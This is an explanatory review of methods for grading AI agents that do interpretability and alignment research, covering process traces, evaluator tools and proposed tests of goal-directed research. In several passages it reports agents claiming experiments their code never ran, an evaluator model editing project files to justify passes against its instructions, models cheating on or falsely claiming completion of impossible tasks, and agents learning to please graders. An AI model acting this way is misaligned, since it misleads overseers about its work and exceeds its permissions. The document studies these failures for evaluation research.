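JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is 0 if they are identical. The researchers measured the distance between every pair of heads on 40 examples. They then gave each head a silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head behaves more like the members of another group. The table shows the average scores.

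| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI in Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems grouped the heads better than chance and usually worse than the human researchers. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On Pythia-160M, the two were almost unrelated. Silhouette scores varied a lot between runs, and the agent's best grouping of the acronym heads scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. A researcher could therefore use the silhouette score to choose among runs when no published answer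 exists.

The measure covers only attention heads. It grades the groups without checking the explanations, so an agent could group the right heads but describe their job incorrectly. It also doesn't show how the agent chose its experiments. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

### Running the code as well as reading the report

A grader can learn more by examining the work behind an answer. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an evaluator based on Claude Code. It reads an interpretability project's plan and report, inspects its data, runs its code, and marks each item on a checklist as pass or fail.

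| Area | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The conclusions match the results, the code carries out the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, the report states its uncertainty, and the main choices have reasons |
| Reproducibility | The code runs and does what the report describes, and a fresh agent that hasn't seen the report gets results within 5% of the original |
| Generalisability | The finding holds for at least one new example and one new model, and any new method works on a similar task |

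The evaluation covered 30 projects, 20 produced by agents and ten written by people. Half of the agents' projects replicated known work and half investigated open-ended questions. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility fault, and 80% had at least one coherence fault. None of the agents' projects passed the check on statistical uncertainty, compared with 60% of the human ones.

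In one project, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed IOI circuit. On its own, that circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than guessing. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The evaluator got 0.72 on the full data.

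Human experts who used the same checklist found 87 faults. The evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. The code also sometimes showed that an agent was not at fault. One expert criticised an agent for switching to another model without a reason, but the code showed that it switched only because the first model had failed to load. The experts were better at noticing some misleading claims, such as a figure in one report that seemed to describe a neuron's average effect across tasks but came from a single translation task.

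The evaluator and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the checklist items. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the evaluator passed about three-quarters of all items, and two graders who each passed that share at random would agree about 63% of the time. The comparison is also limited because the experts had co-written the study and only one of them graded each project. Access to the code clearly helped, since agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator couldn't run the code or could read only the report.

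These checks show whether the work supports its conclusion, but they are much less useful for judging whether the agent should have run a different experiment. An agent could pass nearly every item even if it chose a test that was bound to confirm its first idea.

### When a correct result has a wrong explanation

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls another failure "correct answer, wrong mechanism". The study is from physics, but an interpretability agent could fail in the same way. Agents used a simulation of a light detector in ice to find a measurement that distinguishes muons from electrons by when their light arrives. The share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one is a reliable measurement. The overall spread of arrival times is less reliable, because it hardly separates the two particles at 10 metres.

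In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 models, the agent reached a result that held up, but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted or extended it to conditions where it didn't hold.

In one run, the prompt included a false statement about which particle produces more early light, and the agent tested it and correctly rejected it. The agent then chose the overall spread as its measurement, claiming that a muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table showed spreads of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons at 10 metres. The spread did distinguish the particles at 20 and 25 metres, so a grader who checked only those distances would have accepted the result. The agent would also have passed a test of whether it rejects false statements.

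Eulig therefore recommends grading three things separately: whether the result is correct, whether the explanation holds wherever the agent says it does, and whether the agent acknowledges limits and revises its conclusions when the evidence requires it. To check the explanation, a grader uses it to predict what will happen under conditions the agent didn't use to support it, then runs the experiment. For example, if an agent says that an attention head finds the recipient of a gift, the grader can use that explanation to predict where the head will attend in a sentence about three people.

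This check caught four of the seven wrong explanations. A second check caught the other three, but it required knowing the right measurement in advance. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their success on these seven cases doesn't show how well they would work on new ones. Passing the first check doesn't prove an explanation is right, since a wrong one can make some correct predictions. Because Eulig alone classified the runs and the samples are small, the study shows that the failure happens but not how often.

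### What a research trace must contain

To judge a single choice, a grader needs to know what the agent knew at the time and what else it could have done. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, list 24 types of research decision, including what to do next, whether to stop and whether to change direction. They argue that each one needs its context, a set of options and a standard for judging the answer. A trace of an interpretability investigation should therefore record at least five things for each step:

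- the alternatives, including experiments the agent considered and didn't run
- what each explanation predicts, written before the experiment
- the result, with the code and raw output, even if the run failed
- how the result changed the probability of each explanation
- why the agent continued or stopped, with the remaining budget and the best experiment it left undone

Ordinary logs leave much of this out, but the protocol from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, described earlier, records most of what they omit. It records the agent's probabilities and a prediction for each hypothesis, and nobody can delete or rewrite an entry. The agent can call a hypothesis supported only once its probability reaches 0.8, and refuted only once it falls to 0.2. It has to give a reason for setting aside a hypothesis it can't test further. The protocol doesn't record the experiments the agent decided against,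 so a grader still couldn't see whether it passed over a better one.

A complete trace can also be too messy to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted errors in research reports and asked other agents to find them. One report had changed an error rate from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine agents noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table. In another case, all three agents missed the removal of a warning about using the same data to choose and test a model. Each claim in a report should therefore link to the output that supports it.

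### Scoring a short trace

In an invented example, an agent studies an attention head and considers three explanations. The head may attend to the previous token everywhere (probability 0.5), attend to it only inside people's names (0.3), or have no consistent pattern (0.2). The table shows what the agent recorded in two steps. A grader gives 2 marks for a sound entry, 1 for a partly sound one and 0 for a missing or unsound one.

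| Item | Step 1 | Mark | Step 2 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Test 20 more full names, or 20 phrases without names. Choose the names because they are ready | 1 | Test phrases without names, or patch the head. Choose the phrases because the first two explanations disagree about them | 2 |
| Predictions | "Everywhere" predicts at least 18 of 20. No prediction for the others | 1 | "Everywhere" predicts at least 18 of 20, and "only in names" at most 4 | 2 |
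| Result | 19 of 20 | 2 | 8 of 20 | 2 |
| Change of belief | "Everywhere" rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | "Everywhere" falls from 0.9 to 0.85, because the result is "probably noise" | 0 |
| Reason for the next move | Continue, because the head may behave differently outside names | 2 | Stop, because the answer matches a published label. Three-quarters of the budget remains | 0 |

In step 1, both leading explanations predict that the head attends to the previous token in names. The result rules out only "no consistent pattern", so the probability of "everywhere" should have risen to about 0.63.

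Step 2 was a much better test, but the agent misread the result. If the head attended to the previous token 90% of the time, chance would produce 8 or fewer out of 20 in less than one run in a million. The result doesn't fit "only in names" well either. If the head did this 20% of the time outside names, chance would produce 8 or more in about 3% of runs. The agent should have looked for a new explanation. For example, the head might also respond to other fixed phrases.

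The agent reports a previous-token head. If that is also the published label, a grader who checks only the answer gives the agent full marks. The trace earns 12 out of 20, but the separate marks are more useful than the total. The agent recorded its results accurately and improved its choice of test, but it misread the evidence both times and stopped too soon. It needs help interpreting results, for example from a program that calculates the new probabilities. A scaffold that suggested better experiments would do little for this agent.

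The grader didn't have to know what the head really does, so the same method could work in an open-ended investigation, although the marking scheme is untested. The method works best if the grader marks each choice before seeing its result. Otherwise, the grader may mistake a good test with a disappointing result for a bad one, or a lucky guess for good judgement.

### Whether stated reasons can be trusted

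An agent's stated reason may not be what caused its choice. Claude could list the IOI circuit from memory, but it never mentioned during its investigations that it recognised the task. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have tested a circuit by disabling components, although their code contained no such experiment. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the agent's starting list.

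Probabilities that an agent reports about its own beliefs have a similar weakness. In the protocol from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, the agent chooses the probabilities and also certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5. The record doesn't show whether the agent was right to be confident in those hypotheses or didn't test them hard enough.

Much of a trace is useful even if the stated reasons are false. A prediction with a reliable timestamp shows what the agent committed to before the result, and the code shows which experiment it ran. A grader can also test a stated reason by changing the circumstances. In the invented example, the agent says it stopped because its answer matched a published label. The grader could remove the label and restart the agent several times from the same point. If the agent stops just as often, the label probably wasn't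 the cause.

Grading could also make agents' stated reasons less trustworthy. If developers train agents to get high marks for their traces, the agents may learn to write convincing reasons without making better choices. It would be harder to get high marks this way if developers graded whether the agents' predictions came true on new data.

### Whether a model can grade another model's judgement

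People can't read every trace, so other models will probably do much of the grading. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that model auditors who saw only a finished paper performed close to chance at detecting four kinds of research fault. They were significantly more accurate when they also had the logs and code.

Model graders can also be unreliable. Bai and colleagues' evaluator tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to pass projects. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to the files and counted an item as a pass only if all three runs passed it.

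A model can also report faults that aren't there. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 cases in which an auditor had objected to code that passed its tests. In 11 of them, the researchers could run the code on inputs taken from the objection and compare the output with that of a correct program. The outputs differed in two cases and matched in nine. The other nine objections gave no usable input, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were right.

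*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) calculates some process measures from the scores an agent receives during its work, so no model has to judge the process. One measure compares the final score with the best score at any step, which shows whether the agent lost its best result. Open-ended interpretability work rarely provides such intermediate scores.

These audits mainly test whether a grader can find errors in finished work. Zeng and colleagues come closer to grading choices. They trained a small model on cases in which written rules determine the right decision, and it chose correctly in 89.4% of new cases. When they trained it without the details of each research situation, it chose correctly in only 27.8%. But in a check on 60 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark, another model that hadn't seen the rules' answers agreed with them in only 15, about as often as chance. So the high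 score shows that a model can learn the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules capture good research judgement.

Human graders can agree closely when they look for something specific. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), two researchers coded 11 agent runs for behaviours such as changing one variable at a time. Their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement may be lower on whether an experiment was the best one available, since experts often prefer different approaches. Researchers could measure this by asking several interpretability experts to rate the same next steps, with later results hidden. They could then check whether a model's ratings match the experts' ratings as often as the experts' ratings match each other.

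## Testing whether an agent works backward from a safety goal

An agent can score well on research process while studying something nobody needs to know. Checking whether its report mentions the safety goal won't reveal this. Suppose a team asks an agent to help decide whether to release a model. The agent trains a sparse autoencoder, labels some features and writes that the labels "support a safer release decision". It might have run the same experiments for any other goal, or for none. To learn whether the goal affected the work, the team has to find out what the agent would have done with a different goal.

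### What the published tests measure

Several studies from 2026 test research judgement, but none appears to change an agent's safety goal and check whether its experiments change too. The closest in subject is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced safety researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off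 by about ten points.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair would matter more for making advanced AI safer. The models' answers correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models may still have been right about importance, because the researchers also considered how practical and how new each proposal was.

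The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions were to judge the proposal itself. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised five models' accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. An agent with this bias could follow the wording of a safety goal but miss its purpose.

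*TASTE* offers little evidence about interpretability agents, because the instructions for writing proposals ruled out work with SAEs and circuits. The instructions also called for reasoning backward from making advanced AI go well, so the proposals can't show whether a model would do this unprompted.

Other studies test how agents choose experiments, but without a safety goal. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models recent papers on language processing and had each agent propose five small experiments and rank them. Separate agents then attempted all the experiments, and three models judged the results. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well.

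*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) fixed the problem and the measure of success, and left the agent to design experiments and interpret the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' scores with less than half the compute. Jaffe and Sherburn say they didn't test whether agents can pick problems worth solving.

Three more benchmarks judge ideas, but a proposal could do well on all three and be irrelevant to safety. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers went on to publish. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched each other's. They often shared a paper's problem but rarely its concrete approach. *TastyBench* (2025) had models predict how quickly papers would collect citations. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,099 machine-learning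 proposals to test whether models can recognise a sound method.

The gap may partly reflect how companies use agents. Kanke cites METR's early 2026 assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that they let agents choose research priorities or control spending.

The four tests below are proposals. No published study appears to have run any of them on an interpretability agent, although researchers in other fields have given agents impossible tasks.

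### Change the goal

A team could start with a planted-behaviour model that flatters its users and give an agent 20 separate runs with the same model, tools and budget. Before each run, a coin flip decides which of two goals the agent receives:

- **Release:** help the company decide whether to offer the model to people who want medical advice.
- **Monitoring:** help engineers build a detector that reads the model's activations and flags flattery as it happens.

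The two goals call for different experiments. The release decision depends on how often the model agrees with a user's false belief about a treatment. Building a detector requires activations from both flattering and honest answers, and a check that it doesn't raise false alarms when the model sincerely praises good work.

The team then removes the agent's stated reasons from each run, along with comments and file names that could give the goal away. A rater sees only the experiments and guesses the goal. The rater should see every experiment in the run, because some early steps, such as checking that a steering tool works, make sense for both goals.

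If the goal had no effect on the experiments, each guess would have a 50% chance of being right, and the rater would average 10 out of 20. The chance of at least 17 correct guesses would be:

P(17 or more) = (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013

The four numbers in the first bracket are the numbers of ways to get exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 guesses right. Guessing at random would produce a score of 17 or more about once in 800 times, so such a score would be strong evidence that the goal affected the agent's choices.

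A lower score would be harder to interpret, because even if the experiments contain enough clues for the rater to be right 70% of the time, the rater would reach 17 out of 20 in only about 11% of tests. With 100 runs, luck would produce at least 66 correct guesses even less often than at least 17 out of 20, but the same rater would reach 66 more than 80% of the time.

The results from *TASTE* suggest another check, since an agent may respond to the words in a goal without considering what the decision requires. The team could write two versions of the release goal that use different words but call for the same experiments. If the rater can tell the two versions apart as easily as the release and monitoring goals, the agent is probably responding to the wording.

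Passing the test shows that the goal affects which experiments the agent chooses, but the agent may still choose badly. For the release goal, it might ask the model 500 medical questions, none of which contains a false belief for the model to agree with. For the monitoring goal, it might test its detector only on the examples used to train it. The rater could guess both goals correctly from these experiments, even though neither set would be useful.

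Experts could test the agent's judgement by scoring how useful each run would be for each goal, without knowing which goal the agent had. A good agent's experiments should score higher for its own goal, and high enough to be worth running. These scores would be less reliable than the guesses, which have a known right answer. In a study by Baig and colleagues, researchers' first, individual preferences between safety proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion, so the experts should discuss the runs before giving final scores.

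### Plant a distraction

An agent that works backward from a goal should be able to ignore interesting results that are irrelevant to it. To test this, the team could give the agent the release goal and include a striking but irrelevant finding in its starting results, such as that the model represents the months of the year as points on a circle. In a second set of runs, the team would replace this finding with a dull one of the same length.

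The team then measures how much of its budget the agent spends on the planted finding. If the agent spends 30% of its budget on the circle and 5% on the dull result, the distraction took up about 25% of the budget. The agent may need a quick experiment to establish that the finding is irrelevant, so the team should decide in advance how much spending to allow.

The agent could also pass the test by ignoring everything unexpected. The team therefore needs runs where the same finding is useful for the goal, such as when the goal is to discover why the model gets dates wrong in a calendar app. In those runs, a good agent should do more work on the circle.

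The order of the results could also affect which one the agent pursues. In Kanke's study, agents ranked the experiment they had written first as the best in 47% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. An agent might pursue the circle just because it came first, so the test should vary where the circle appears in the results.

Kanke suggests a related study, in which agents divide a fixed budget among their own experiments and revise the split after the first results. Adding an irrelevant lead would make it a test of whether agents get distracted. The test can show whether an agent keeps to the amount of curiosity a team asked for, but not how much curiosity is desirable, which interpretability researchers still dispute.

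### Test the decision

The first two tests examine the agent's experiments, but a team also needs to know whether the report helps someone make a better decision. Suppose the team has 40 models that nobody used while developing the agent, and ten of them have a planted fault. The agent investigates each model and writes a report. A reader who doesn't know which models are faulty then uses the reports to decide whether to release each one.

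Another reader makes the same decisions from a simple baseline, such as the model's answers to 50 standard prompts. Almost any report might be better than no information, so the agent's report should lead to better decisions than the method the team would otherwise use. In this invented example, a reader loses 10 points for releasing a faulty model and 1 point for holding back a sound one.

| Source of information | Faulty models released (of 10) | Sound models held back (of 30) | Total cost |
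|---|---|---|---|
| 50 standard prompts | 4 | 3 | 43 |
| Agent's reports | 2 | 12 | 32 |

The agent's reports lead to better decisions here, mainly because they prevent two bad releases. But if the penalty for holding back a sound model were 3 points, the total penalties would be 49 for the prompts and 56 for the reports, and the team would do better without the agent. The team has to set these penalties before it sees the results. It also needs to test more than ten faulty models, since the difference between missing two and missing four could easily be luck.

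This test measures whether the work was useful, regardless of how the agent chose it. An agent might always run the same experiments, which happen to suit release decisions. The team could check for this by repeating the test with another decision that needs different evidence.

### Make the goal unreachable

A team could ask an agent which training documents caused a model's flattery, but give it no access to the training data or any record of it. An agent that reasons backward should notice early that the last step needs data it doesn't have, while one that starts from its available tools may label some features related to flattery and present them as the answer.

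The closest evidence comes from impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5, in 29% of samples, falsely said it had completed the task. Newer models may behave differently, and an agent may find it harder to recognise an impossible research goal than an impossible program. As the gene-activity study showed, agents may also answer anyway if the format requires an answer, so an interpretability agent should have an explicit option to report that it can't reach the goal.

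Each impossible task also needs a possible version, in this case the same question with the training data supplied. Suppose the agent correctly reports a problem in 15 of 20 impossible tasks. This is a good result if it gives up on only one of the 20 possible ones, but not if it gives up on 12. The team should also record how many experiments the agent ran before it reported the problem, because an agent that reasons backward should need few to find it.

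A harder version of the test would ask the agent to prove that a model will never deceive anyone. No finite set of conversations can prove this. The agent should say so and state what it can establish, such as how often the model deceives users in a particular kind of task.

### When nobody can judge the answer

In most of these tests, the team knows something the agent doesn't, such as which goal the team assigned or which models have faults. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research is riskiest on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where people have no such knowledge and can't reliably judge the result. Examples include deciding what an experiment on a planted-behaviour model implies about a future system, and combining many related findings into one estimate of whether that system is safe.

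The argument applies even if the agent isn't trying to sabotage the research. Developers train agents partly on human approval. If human evaluators consistently misjudge some kind of work, agents will learn to produce work that looks right to those evaluators, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment, a company might rely on a mistaken safety assessment and release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

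Human research also has undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that errors in automated research will be harder to find, but they don't measure this. They also say many errors current models make are still relatively easy to catch.

They include choosing research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise. This is a problem for any test of backchaining that relies on expert opinion. If the experts are wrong about which experiments help with safety, an agent that has learned their preferences will do well on the test and make the same mistake. The problem affects the decision test less because its answers come from planted faults, but someone still has to judge whether those faults resemble the ones that matter.

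Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing an agent on research that people finished after the agent's training data ended. A team could give the agent the notes and results from the first half of an interpretability project and ask it what to do next. The second half would show where the researchers' choice led, but not whether a different choice would have been better.

### Which kinds of alignment work the tests cover

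Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work that agents might take over into three kinds:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments once someone has decided what to aim for.
- **Conceptual research** works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- **Direct alignment work** makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

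The goal-change and distraction tests cover empirical research, because the team supplies the goal. A team could adapt the decision test for direct work by having the agent correct a faulty model and then checking how the model behaves in new situations. The unreachable-goal test partly covers conceptual research, because the agent has to recognise that no available measurement would answer the question. But an agent could pass all four tests and still be unable to tell whether the goal was good.

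Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, although it is often the hardest part of an empirical project. This design work is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress. Empirical research needs much the same skills as other AI research, so agents may be able to do a lot of it before they can choose good measures. People would then need to specify more carefully what agents should measure.

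*TasteVal* includes a partial test of this skill. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and gave the agents only a general description of what to achieve. Claude Opus 5's efficiency relative to the human experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts could see their scores.

Both models built their own measures in almost every run. Opus 5 often chose public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, and its measure often predicted the hidden score poorly. An interpretability team could similarly ask an agent to design a test for hidden goals, then try that test on models whose goals are known.

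### Gaming and proxies that drift

An agent can game a test by breaking its rules. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks private. They also had a model audit every run for cheating, and people confirmed what it found. The audit flagged none of the final submissions from the four current leading models. Across all models, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rate of cheating partly to careful design of the tasks and instructions.

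A score can also stop tracking the goal without any cheating. *TastyBench* describes citation speed as probably a flawed stand-in for good research. Zhong and colleagues considered a similar problem with their own measure, since a proposal that matches no later paper might be an opportunity researchers missed. They had experts rate proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the proposals that matched no paper got the lowest ratings. This supports the measure for now, but the check would need repeating if developers began training agents to match future papers.

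The proposed tests could drift in the same way. An agent trained on the goal-change test might learn to make its goal obvious to the rater by adding a few unnecessary experiments. A team could detect this by training on the goal-change test and keeping the decision test for evaluation only. If the rater's score rises from 14 to 19 out of 20 during training but decisions based on the agent's reports don't improve, the agent has probably learned to show which goal it was given without getting better at serving it.
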